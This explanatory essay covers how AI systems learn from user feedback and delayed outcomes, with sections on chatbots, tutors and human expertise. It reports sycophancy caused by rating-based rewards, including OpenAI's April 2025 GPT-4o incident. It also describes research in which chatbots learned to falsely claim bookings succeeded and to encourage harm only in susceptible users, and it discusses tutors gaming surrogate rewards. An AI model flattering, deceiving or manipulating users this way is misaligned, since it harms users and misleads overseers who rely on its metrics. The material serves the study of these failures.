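A company with a live product can change what its model says and see how people respond, which old recordings don't allow. The product becomes a training loop when the company serves a policy to its users, collects their reactions, updates the policy and serves the new version.

In September 2026, OpenAI said ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. If each had only one conversation a week, ChatGPT would have 10,000 conversations every five seconds, about as many as the typical canvasser in the persuasion experiments had had in their career. OpenAI can't train on all of them. Its terms let it use conversations from personal accounts unless the user opts out, but by default it doesn't train on those of business customers.

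### How often does the policy change?

The simplest way to learn from users is an A/B test, in which a company randomly assigns people to one of two fixed versions of a product. Neither version learns anything during the test, but the company finds out which does better.

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this kind at Meta. An advertiser types some text, a language model suggests variations, and the advertiser chooses which to run. An earlier model had learned by imitating rewritten advertisements. To train its replacement, AdLlama, the researchers used past campaigns in which an advertiser had tried several texts with the same picture, title and target audience. A reward model learned to predict which of two texts had the higher click rate, and AdLlama then practised writing text that the reward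 model scored. Pairing ads that differed only in their text removed much of the confounding that makes sales calls hard to compare, since a better picture couldn't explain the extra clicks.

The A/B test ran for ten weeks in early 2024 and involved 34,849 American advertisers. Those with AdLlama had a click rate 6.7% higher than those with the imitation model (roughly 3.3% of views instead of 3.1%). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 13%, so the true gain could be very small. Advertisers also seemed to like AdLlama's suggestions more, creating an average of 19.9 variations instead of 16.8. But a click is only a proxy for a purchase, which Jiang and colleagues considered too rare to use as a reward. AdLlama also learned from old advertisements, and the researchers did not retrain it on people's reactions to its own.

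Other developers retrain their models repeatedly, in batches. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes this process for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta produced 15 versions of the underlying model between January 2024 and September 2025, about one every six weeks, and released the last eight to the public. For each version, the developers sampled recent conversations, removed near-duplicates and anything that failed privacy or safety checks, and limited any one character to 3% of the data. They then trained new reward models, updated the chat model and ran a seven-day A/B test. Seven of the eight public versions increased engagement, and the largest gains on Meta's two measures of it were 8.8% and 19.4%.

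Millions of people supplied the conversations, but their reactions had a surprisingly small role in this training. Nie and colleagues found the reactions noisy even after heavy filtering, so the main reward came from a much smaller group of paid annotators who compared replies, sometimes while chatting with a character themselves. The developers tried five kinds of user reaction and kept two, a thumbs-up and whether the person wrote back within ten minutes, which they used only to help choose training examples.

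Some companies now update their models so often that training is almost continuous. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, described its method in March 2026 in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. Each cycle collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from people using its coding model. The software turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, checks it on standard tests and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. In an A/B test, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The new version was also 10.3% faster, which may have pleased some users by itself.

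Cursor trains on live use to learn from programmers' reactions, even though programming is not a human-facing skill. Jackson and colleagues find the computer much easier to simulate than the person using it. The method also depends on quick reactions, which usually come within an hour of a suggested edit.

### A robot in a shopping mall

A system can also learn after every encounter. In *What you reward is what you learn*, Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) put a 28-centimetre talking robot next to the floor map of a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days. It gave directions and chatted with visitors in more than 1,400 encounters. At the start of each one, an algorithm chose one of six speaking styles, which combined slow, normal or fast speech with concise or detailed answers.

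The algorithm, Thompson sampling, keeps two numbers for each style, α and β. It adds 1 to α after a success and 1 to β after a failure. Before the next encounter, it draws a random success rate for each style from a distribution called Beta(α, β), whose average is

α / (α + β)

and uses the style with the highest draw. Suppose both numbers start at 1. After three successes and two failures, the average is 4/7, or 57%, but the draws vary widely. After 60 successes and 40 failures, the average is 60% and most draws fall within five percentage points of it. A style with few trials therefore sometimes gets a high draw and another chance, while the algorithm gradually abandons one that keeps failing.

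Song and colleagues ran the algorithm separately with three definitions of success. They also ran the robot with styles chosen at random.

| Definition of success | Style used most often | Success rate with learning | Success rate with random styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor rates the encounter at least 6 out of 7 | Normal speed, detailed | 57.3% | 58.0% |
| Conversation ends with a farewell or thanks | Normal speed, concise | 35.8% | 36.9% |
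| At least two exchanges | Slow, concise | 57.0% | 57.8% |

The robot learned to favour a different style under each reward, which makes sense if visitors who want to chat need different treatment from those who want directions. But learning produced no visible improvement over random choice. Song and colleagues consider that comparison unfair because they collected most of the random-choice data on holidays and most of the learning data on weekdays, when the visitors were different. Fast, detailed speech led to a farewell or thanks in 35 of 74 trials with random choice but in none of 8 with the learning algorithm, which suggests how different the visitors may have been.

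Some of the robot's preferences may also be due to chance. Under the first reward, its favourite style succeeded 60.8% of the time, while normal, concise speech succeeded 63.3%. The robot had fewer than 500 encounters per reward in which to compare six styles. Collecting more would have been laborious because, for two of the rewards, three researchers watched each encounter by video and voted on whether it had succeeded.

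### Why more reactions don't fix a bad signal

A large product can easily collect enough reactions to tell a real difference from chance. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's general chatbot on the heart symbols that users can attach to its messages. Only about 1 message in 1,000 gets a heart. If two versions of the chatbot each sent 10,000 messages and received 10 and 13 hearts, the difference could easily be chance. The researchers' A/B test had at least a million messages per version, enough to distinguish about 1,000 hearts from 1,280.

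More data can't help if the reaction measures the wrong thing, however. The average reward that a reply receives from n people is

average reward = V + b + e

where V is the reply's real value to them, b is a bias in how they react and e is random error. The typical size of e shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but b stays the same. As an invented example, suppose a flattering reply gets a thumbs-up from 60% of people and an honest, more useful one from 55%. With 100 ratings of each, the honest reply would come out ahead about a fifth of the time by luck. With a million ratings of each, it would almost never do so. The extra data would make the developer more certain of the wrong answer.

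Han and colleagues saw something similar with the hearts. They trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which would receive a heart, then trained versions of the chatbot that gave this prediction different weights alongside helpfulness and safety. The version that gave it the most weight received 28% more hearts, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It had learned to say goodbye more often, because people often give a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the chatbot asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one example, it answered a greeting by telling the user how nice it had been to chat.

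The researchers chose hearts because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in their second week. But somebody who gives a heart in reply to a friendly goodbye may not have the same reason to come back as somebody who gives one because the chatbot was useful. Goodhart's law describes this risk. A smaller weight on hearts caused less damage, raising hearts by 9.7% and lowering helpfulness by 4%.

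In April 2025, OpenAI released an update with a related fault to all ChatGPT users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update made GPT-4o, then the main ChatGPT model, noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. OpenAI also suspected that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the problem worse, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

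Before the release, OpenAI had tried the update on a small share of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. The automated tests also looked good. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because users had responded well. It completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before the longer account, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

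This episode complicates the claim that developers need live people to check what a system has learned. OpenAI did test the model on live people, but it measured whether they liked the replies, and people like flattery. A few experienced testers who talked to the model at length noticed something the A/B test had missed. OpenAI has since said it will let such testers' judgements block a release even when the metrics are good.

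### Learning whom to manipulate

Averages over all users can also hide what happens to a few. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on approval from simulated users. In one set of conversations, the user asked for help with a booking, but the software failed. Users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another set, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave the chatbot higher ratings when it encouraged them. It learned to do so within a few rounds, despite its earlier safety training.

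The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the second set susceptible, meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. Background information about each user hinted at whether they were susceptible, for instance by describing them as easily convinced. The chatbot learned to encourage the susceptible users while giving sensible advice to nearly everyone else. A company that looked at average ratings would see nothing wrong, because the harmed users were few and gave good ratings.

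Attempts to prevent this were only partly successful. Adding ordinary safety examples made little difference, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data often worked better. In the booking conversations, though, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often changed little.

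No real person took part, and the researchers had instructed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. The experiment therefore didn't measure how common such users are or how easily a model could recognise them in real conversations. It does show that a model trained on approval can learn to treat users differently according to what each will reward. A good salesperson or teacher also adapts to each person, and a developer who uses ratings to teach a system that skill may also teach it to manipulate.

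### Limits on experimenting with people

A system that learns by trial and error with people can hurt them, whereas a chess program can lose a million games without hurting anyone. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) give the example of phone apps that learn when to send a message about a person's health. Badly timed messages are a burden, and people may respond by deleting the app. The developer then can't learn from the people it served worst. The survey contrasts this with a racing program that beat champion players at the video game Gran Turismo after training entirely in simulation, where crashes did no damage.

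Companies can reduce the harm by trying a new policy on a small share of users first. But 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users would still be 12 million people. Most of them would have accepted the company's terms, which is weak consent to any particular experiment. They wouldn't normally know which version they had or what behaviour the company was testing. Training on their conversations also raises a privacy problem, since people tell chatbots about their health, their relationships and other people who haven't consented.

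University researchers usually have to meet stricter standards, as a team at the University of Zurich found. Over several months in 2024 and 2025, the team posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with their opinions. It did not tell the users or the forum's moderators until afterwards. Some comments claimed to come from people with relevant experience, such as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. For others, a language model first guessed personal details about the person receiving the reply, such as age, sex and politics, from their earlier posts.

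When the moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, many users were angry, and the moderators complained to the university. Reddit said it would take legal action. The researchers defended the secrecy as necessary for a realistic test, but decided not to publish their results. Realistic tests are hard to run openly, because people may respond differently if they know they are talking to a machine or taking part in a study. The later persuasion experiments avoided much of the objection by recruiting paid participants, but the setting was less realistic.

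These limits matter most for skills in which mistakes have serious consequences. A developer can test two ways of explaining fractions with little risk, but few firms would let a system test different ways of dismissing employees to see which led to the fewest lawsuits.

### Which skills does chat traffic exercise?

People ask chatbots to explain things, improve their writing, advise them and keep them company, so live traffic gives a model plenty of practice at all of these. Training on users' reactions also seems to have the greatest effect where the conversation is most personal. In the experiment with hearts, the largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Meta's characters got better at both staying in character and keeping people engaged, and the share of instructions they followed rose from 59.2% to 84.8% during the project.

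Chat traffic gives a model less practice at dealing with someone who wants something different. When a person asks ChatGPT how to get a pay rise, the two are on the same side. The model practises giving advice about negotiation, but it never talks to the employer, whose reaction decides whether the advice was any good. The user may come back and describe what happened, but many won't, and those who do can give only one side's account. AdLlama's adverts had to persuade strangers, but readers could only click or scroll past, so the model got no practice at answering objections. Teaching is common in chat, but pupils rate an explanation long before an exam tests whether they learned from it.

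Chatbot conversations contain almost no record of managing a team for a year. A manager might ask a chatbot to help write a difficult email or prepare for an appraisal, which records one moment from one person's point of view. It leaves out how the employee took the email, whether colleagues thought it was fair and whether anyone later resigned. Even a million such conversations can't replace following one team for a year, because much of the skill is dealing with the consequences of earlier decisions. For a system to learn that skill from deployment, its developer would need it to manage real teams, or would need detailed records of what human managers do, linked to results such as missed deadlines and staff turnover.

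Cursor expects a milder version of this problem as its coding model takes on longer tasks. Users will react less often, but each reaction should be more informative because they will be judging finished work. Its loop can now run four times a day. A loop that rewarded a manager for the team's annual results could run only once a year, however many teams took part.

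## How can an AI tutor learn when results arrive months later?

Teaching also has a long feedback delay. At the end of a lesson, a tutoring app can measure whether the pupil liked it, how long they stayed and how many questions they got right with the tutor's help, but not what they will be able to do alone next term. These measurements are proxy rewards, like a chatbot's thumbs-up ratings. Training a tutor on them works only if the changes that improve them also improve the pupil's later unaided work.

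### Better practice, worse exams

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey, in which one of these signals rose while learning fell. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took a closed-book exam on very similar problems. The researchers assigned about 50 classes to three kinds of practice. Some classes used only books and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had teachers' solutions, notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints instead of answers.

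Compared with books, GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and did not significantly change exam scores. The marks below, out of 100, come from an earlier version of the paper, Bastani and colleagues' *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. Each chatbot group's mark is the book group's average plus that chatbot's estimated effect.

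| Practice with | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Students often used GPT Base just to get the answer. When the researchers asked it ten times for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. But the harm was not clearly greater on exam questions whose practice versions GPT Base tended to get wrong, so the researchers mainly blame the copying rather than GPT Base's errors.

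The students' own opinions were no better a guide than their practice scores. Those who had used GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those who had used GPT Tutor wrongly thought it had improved their exam results.

The exam came straight after the practice. Dolan (2026) points out in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* that the researchers measured only short-term outcomes, so it is unknown whether the loss lasted until the end of the year. But taking the chatbot away was enough to expose the harm, and a developer could do that within a single lesson.

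*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) has some evidence of a more lasting loss. It uses supervised tests in which AI was forbidden to compare mathematics problems that students can easily hand to an AI with problems they can't. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the odds of a correct answer to the first kind fell by 25% relative to the second. The study was not an experiment, and the confidence interval runs from 2% to 44%.

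### Tutors that taught well

Other AI tutors have improved students' unaided scores. Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) describes a trial with 194 physics students, led by lecturers Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller. Each student took one lesson in class and another at home with an AI tutor, in consecutive weeks. The average test score was 4.4 after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class, and preliminary results suggested that students learned about twice as much with the tutor. But KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* reports that students took the tests at the end of each session and that staff supervised the home sessions over Zoom. The trial therefore does not show how much students remembered by the final exam, or whether they would have used the tutor on their own.

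*StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors with human ones. Each AI tutor was a language model with two sets of written instructions, one for planning the lesson and one for teaching it. Students took a practice test for the GRE, an American exam for entry to graduate school, then had an hour of tutoring and took another test with different questions. Those with AI tutors improved as much as those with human tutors. This result counts against the claim that a system must practise on live students to teach a one-hour lesson well. As with persuasion, though, outsiders don't know how much the underlying models had already learned from people who used them to study.

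Google and the education company Eedi tested LearnLM, a model Google had trained further for teaching, in British classrooms. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that the trial involved 165 students at five secondary schools, and that expert tutors supervised the model's messages and could revise them. *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*, the AEA RCT Registry entry for a larger follow-up, reports that students tutored this way were 5.5 percentage points more likely to answer new questions correctly than students with human tutors alone. The supervisors approved 76% of the model's messages without substantial changes. The result therefore reflects the combined work of the model and the tutors. It measures whether students could apply what they had learned to new questions, not whether they remembered it months later.

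A larger trial tested an AI tutor called Medly with students revising for GCSE science, the exams that English pupils take at about 16. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) found that students with Medly scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on the final test than students who revised as usual. But only 644 of the 929 students took that test, and the dropout rate was higher in the usual-revision group (33.2%) than in the Medly group (27.7%). The trial would exaggerate Medly's benefit if the extra dropouts were strong students, and understate it if they were weak.

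### A five-month course in Taipei

Few trials run long enough to test lasting learning. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which only 13 of 44 studies of learning with ChatGPT lasted more than eight weeks. The paper reports a trial in a five-month Python course for students at ten high schools in Taipei. All the students had the same teaching material and the same chatbot, which was instructed not to give answers until a student had made a real effort. An algorithm picked the difficulty of each practice problem for a randomly chosen half of the students, while the rest followed a fixed order from easy to hard.

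Students sat a written exam without digital devices at the end of the course. They had worked through ten modules in order, so the exam covered some material they had practised months before. Among the 770 students in the analysis, those with the algorithm scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 56th percentile. Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. Chung and colleagues note that 0.15 standard deviations equals six to nine months of school by some estimates, but estimates of how much students learn in a year differ greatly between countries.

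This is stronger evidence of lasting learning than the Harvard result, but on a narrower question. The trial shows that a system can get better at choosing what a student should work on next, which is a large part of a human tutor's job. Both groups had the chatbot, so the trial doesn't show whether talking to it helped anyone.

### How developers train tutors

Many AI tutors get their teaching methods from experts' instructions. Kestin instructed his tutor to keep its replies to a few sentences and reveal only one step of a solution at a time. Developers can also turn such advice into a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring replies, and train the tutor to score well. A rubric provides a reward within seconds, but that reward is based on what experts believe will help students and doesn't measure whether it does.

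In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025), Scarlatos and colleagues added a prediction of how the student would respond. At each point in a tutoring conversation, they collected possible replies from human tutors and several language models. A simulated student, trained on tutoring conversations, estimated how likely each reply was to lead to a correct answer in the student's next message. GPT-4o scored the same replies against principles of good teaching. The researchers then paired good replies with poor ones and trained a small Llama model to make the good ones more likely. The trained tutor's replies were more likely to lead to a correct answer in the next message, and its teaching was comparable in quality to GPT-4o's.

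The method needs both scores. Suppose a pupil says that a half and a third make two-fifths. If the tutor replies "It's five-sixths. Now, what's the answer?", the pupil's next message will almost certainly be correct. On a rubric, that reply can score lower for giving the answer away than one that asks whether the pupil can write both fractions in sixths. But neither score depends on whether the pupil can add fractions a few days later. Scarlatos and colleagues say that further work with real students is highly important.

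Other researchers have tried looking further ahead than the next message. In *Efficient RL for optimizing conversation level outcomes with an LLM-based tutor*, Nam, Gottesman and colleagues (2025) condense the conversation so far into a short description of the student's state. Their tutor uses this description to choose a general course of action that aims for a good result by the end of the conversation, which still comes much sooner than an exam.

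An AI tutor might avoid the delay by imitating good human tutors, who may already know what works in the long run. To imitate them, it has to predict what they would do next. *Exploring LLMs for Predicting Tutor Strategy and Student Outcomes in Dialogues* (Ikram, Scarlatos and Lan, 2025) found that Llama 3 and GPT-4o had difficulty predicting a mathematics tutor's next move, even though the tutor's strategy was a strong indicator of how well the student would do. Newer models may predict better, but a transcript may leave out some of what a tutor knows about a pupil.

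The Taipei algorithm plans over a longer period than these tutors and uses a much simpler simulated student, made up of three numbers: a starting level, a highest achievable level and a speed of learning. It keeps many guesses about these numbers for each real student. After every problem, a language model estimates how many serious attempts the student made and whether they asked the chatbot for explanations or just for answers. The algorithm gives more weight to the guesses that fit this evidence. It then simulates many possible sequences of easy and hard problems, picks the sequence with the best simulated result, sets the first problem in it and repeats the process after the student has worked on it. Chung and colleagues used data from a pilot course the previous summer to set how quickly simulated students improve.

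It is unclear whether anyone has trained a tutor directly on learning measured after a delay. Chung and colleagues judged their algorithm by the final exam, but designed it to maximise its simulated student's progress.

One difficulty with using the exam as a reward is that it says little about any particular decision. If a developer splits N students evenly between two versions of a tutor, the standard error of the difference in their exam scores is about

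2 / √N

standard deviations. For 770 students this is 0.072, so a gain of 0.15 only just stands out from chance. To detect an improvement a third as large equally clearly, the developer would need nine times as many students, or about 7,000. Each student's exam score also reflects hundreds of problems and replies, and doesn't reveal which of them helped.

### Predicting the exam from early measures

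Companies have a similar problem when they want to know how a change to a product will affect customers in a year's time. One solution, developed by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues, is the surrogate index, which *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) defines as a prediction of the long-run outcome from short-term measures and background information. For a tutor, the developer would begin with past students whose early measures and final exam scores are both available, and use them to estimate

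h(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

where Y is the exam score, S is the set of early measures and X is what the developer knew about the student before the teaching began. When a new student has produced the early measures, h gives a predicted exam score. The developer can use this as the reward immediately, without waiting for the exam.

Suppose past data show that each extra mark in a quiz the next day predicts 0.2 more marks in the exam, and each extra mark in a quiz a week later predicts 0.5 more. If a new tutor raises the average by 5 marks in the first quiz and 4 in the second, the index predicts an exam gain of 0.2 × 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 marks.

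The method has worked well in business. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used an index to learn which customers to target, then tracked actual revenue for 18 months. After the first month, the index's estimates of the effect were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. A policy that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat what the company was already doing. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), a study of tests at Netflix, concluded that the benefit of running more and shorter tests probably outweighed the loss of reliability. But neither study was about learning, where short-term and long-term results may differ more.

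*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the assumptions the index depends on. The central one, surrogacy, is that the teaching affects exam scores only through the early measures. If two students have the same background and the same early measures, knowing which tutor each had should not help predict their exam scores. The relationship between early measures and exam scores must also be the same for new students as for past ones. Finally, the comparison between tutors must be fair, which the developer can ensure by assigning students at random.

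### When the prediction has the wrong sign

The Turkish experiment shows how badly the index can fail when it uses only one early measure. Suppose the school had built an index from students who practised with books, and found that each extra practice mark predicted an extra half mark in the exam. The half mark is invented, but the other figures are from the experiment.

| Chatbot | Change in practice score | Predicted change in exam score | Actual change |
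|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | +13.7 | +6.9 | −5.4 |
| GPT Tutor | +36.1 | +18.1 | −0.4 |

Any positive number in place of the half would have predicted a gain from GPT Base. The surrogacy assumption fails because, for a student with a book, a practice score of 42 reflects what the student can do, but for a student with GPT Base, the same score partly reflects what GPT-4 can do. Adding the students' opinions to the index would not have helped much, since the students didn't notice the harm.

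A short quiz without the chatbot would have been a much better measure, but it can still mislead if given too soon. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who could use AI while studying an unfamiliar topic did better on an immediate test, but their advantage had shrunk a week later. In *Do Gains from Generative AI-Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, Akgun and Toker (2026) followed undergraduates for seven weeks after a session in which they tried problems with an AI's help before being taught the material. The session could improve their initial understanding, but how much they retained depended on how they practised afterwards. An index that used only a same-day quiz would not capture the effect of that later practice.

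Time spent is a harder measure to judge. In Taipei, students with the algorithm completed about as many problems as other students but spent longer on them, and the extra time and attempts seemed to account for almost all their gain. This is roughly the pattern surrogacy requires. However, students who choose to work longer may be more motivated, and would then do better in the exam anyway. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that hidden causes of this kind make a surrogate index overestimate long-term effects. In the worst case, called the surrogate paradox, a change improves the early measure but harms the late outcome. A tutor trained to maximise time spent might cause this by making its explanations longer and more entertaining.

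Using an index as a reward also gives the tutor an incentive to exploit it. If the tutor can work out which questions will be in the quiz, it can teach those and neglect the rest of the subject. *StudentBench* only tested its tutors, but it still guarded against this by never showing them the second test and telling them not to speculate about what was in it.

The developer therefore has to keep checking the index against real exams. Eedi's trials suggest how often this might be possible. The company followed its 2025 trial with a 12-week trial of 1,525 students in ten schools, according to Eedi's *Launched*. J-PAL's *Bridging the Gap* describes plans for another in the 2026–27 school year, with about 5,900 students and a standardised mathematics test. Between trials, a developer with a good index could update a tutor many times. Real students would still have to take the early quizzes for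 each update, unless the developer had simulated students who learned and forgot as real ones do.

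## How do people learn these skills?

Human teachers also wait months for exam results, yet people do learn to teach, negotiate, sell and manage. They practise on real people for years, and if that practice is what makes them good, an AI without it may lack something important. But psychologists have found that professionals improve surprisingly little with experience in some of these skills.

### When is experience a good teacher?

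Daniel Kahneman studied errors in people's intuitive judgements, while Gary Klein studied experts whose intuitions were remarkably good. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed that people develop trustworthy intuitions only under two conditions. Their environment must be regular enough that some cues reliably go with particular outcomes, and they must have enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

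Nurses in neonatal intensive care could recognise dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. Poker players can also develop skill, because good bets pay off on average even though any one may lose. But Kahneman and Klein doubt that anyone can learn to predict the price of a single stock or the distant political future, however long they practise, because there are hardly any cues to predict them from.

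At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew. Researchers questioned them about specific cases and found cues that were not yet in the medical literature, then built a course to teach these cues to new nurses. So at least some tacit knowledge can be written down, although extracting it took careful interviewing.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished between "kind" learning environments, where feedback is accurate and reliable, and "wicked" ones, where it is missing or biased (Didau, 2015, *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?*). A weather forecaster works in a kind environment because she soon finds out whether it rained. For a wicked one, Kahneman and Klein repeat Hogarth's example of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he infected the patients himself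 and his predictions came true. A sales manager could make a similar mistake by giving the best leads to the staff she considers talented, then taking their sales as proof that she was right.

In a 1992 review, James Shanteau found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and accountants, but poor performance among experienced clinical psychologists, court judges, personnel selectors and college admissions officers, who all have to judge what people are like or what they will do. Kahneman and Klein think most professionals are skilled at some parts of their work and not at others. For example, psychotherapists may get plenty of feedback about the current session, but feedback on their long-term judgements is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous".

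The other skills can be divided in much the same way.

| Skill | What people find out quickly | What they find out late or never |
|---|---|---|
| Selling | Whether the customer buys | Whether the customer regrets it, and whether another pitch would have worked |
| Negotiating | Whether there is a deal, and on what terms | The worst terms the other side would have accepted |
| Teaching | Whether pupils can answer a question now | What pupils can still do next year |
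| Therapy | Whether the client seems relieved | Whether the client stays well, and why others stopped coming |
| Managing | Whether staff agree to a plan | Whether the plan caused the results that followed |

Selling gives the quickest and clearest feedback of the five skills, especially when the product is cheap and the calls are short. A negotiator can make mistakes for years without noticing, because a seller who is pleased with a price may never learn that the buyer would have paid more. Managing probably gives the worst feedback, because the results arrive late and may be due to a new competitor or a change in the economy.

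### Therapists and teachers over the years

Therapy is a good place to test the value of experience, because many clinics measure their clients' progress. In 2016, Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues, in *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?*, reported on 170 therapists and 6,591 clients at an American university's counselling centre. Before each session, clients filled in a questionnaire about their symptoms, relationships and daily life. The researchers measured each client's improvement as

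d = (first score − last score) / standard deviation of scores

The average was 0.94, similar to the results of clinical trials. But it fell by 0.012 for each year of a therapist's experience, or about one fewer successful outcome per 148 clients each year. The decline is too small to matter much to clients, but the therapists were not improving. More experienced therapists did have slightly fewer clients drop out in the first two sessions.

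The therapists could see their clients' scores throughout, so they had feedback, one of the things learning is supposed to require. But a therapist can see from a score that a client feels worse without knowing which remark was unhelpful, or whether the cause was an argument at home.

The study covers only part of each therapist's career. The centre had an average of 4.7 years of data on each therapist, and less than 2.6 years on half of them. The therapists had started graduate school an average of about five years before their first client in the data, so they may already have learned the basics. The results were much the same when Goldberg and colleagues adjusted for this earlier experience.

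They also report that 39% of the therapists improved. This is weak evidence that those therapists learned anything, because half of the 170 had 19 or fewer clients in the data. With so few clients, about half would appear to improve by luck even if nobody had changed. Therapists' own impressions aren't much help either. In an earlier survey of more than 4,000 therapists, most felt they had developed over their careers.

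*Does practice really make perfect?* (Germer, Weyrich and colleagues, 2022) repeated the study at a German clinic with 241 therapists and 3,432 patients. It also found essentially no link between experience and outcomes, but did find signs that experienced therapists needed fewer sessions to get the same result.

Closer supervision may help, but perhaps only with the case under discussion. The psychologist Daryl Chow describes a 2026 study by Saadet Zumbul and Dennis Kivlighan in which 45 trainee therapists met weekly with supervisors who reviewed recordings of their sessions. The trainees' 192 clients averaged about 60 sessions each. Clients became less distressed as their therapist gained hours of experience (d = 0.31), but this benefit was no greater for later clients. Chow takes this to mean that the trainees learned how to help a particular client but didn't carry the lesson over to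 the next one. The study had no unsupervised group for comparison.

Studies that follow the same teachers over time generally find that their pupils' test scores rise fastest in the teachers' first few years and more slowly after that. Kraft and Papay (2014), in *Can Professional Environments in Schools Promote Teacher Development?*, compared teachers' improvement at schools that teachers rated as more or less supportive. Over ten years, teachers at a school at the 75th percentile for support improved 38% more than those at the 25th. Both groups spent those years teaching real pupils, so hours in the classroom can't explain the difference.

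Better teachers may also have chosen to work in better schools, but an experiment in Tennessee avoided this problem. It paired teachers rated low on particular skills with colleagues at the same school who were good at them, and asked each pair to work on those skills together. *Learning Job Skills from Colleagues at Work* (Papay, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) found that the weaker teachers' pupils scored 0.12 standard deviations higher than pupils in comparison classes.

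### What kind of practice helps?

The psychologist Anders Ericsson argued that experts get better through deliberate practice, which means working on specific weaknesses with immediate feedback and a chance to try again. Therapists seeing one client after another and salespeople working through a list of calls do little of this.

In *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions* (2014), Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald combined 88 studies and found that the amount of deliberate practice accounted for about a quarter of the variation in performance in games, about a fifth in music and sport, only about 4% in education, and 1% or less in the professions. Practice also accounted for about 24% of the variation in highly predictable activities such as running, but only about 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an aircraft emergency.

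Ericsson replied that many of the studies in the meta-analysis had measured much looser activities than deliberate practice, a term he reserved for exercises that a teacher chooses for a particular student. In 2019 he and Kyle Harwell reanalysed only the studies that they thought met this definition, and put the share at 29%. This strengthens the case for deliberate practice in general, but leaves open how much it helps therapists or managers, who seldom get it.

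The evidence from therapists is mixed. Chow and five colleagues studied 17 therapists and their 1,632 clients in *The role of deliberate practice* (2015). Therapists who spent more time trying to improve their skills had better results, while years of experience made no significant difference. With only 17 therapists, a few unusual ones could have produced this pattern. A Dutch team later found no link between the time therapists said they spent on learning and their clients' outcomes. An entry in FORRT's replication database, *The role of deliberate practice in the development of highly effective psychotherapists*, lists this as a failed replication.

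Results were more encouraging at a Canadian agency that tracked outcomes, gave its therapists feedback and had them practise what they found difficult. Its 153 therapists improved slightly over seven years, though this study also had no comparison group.

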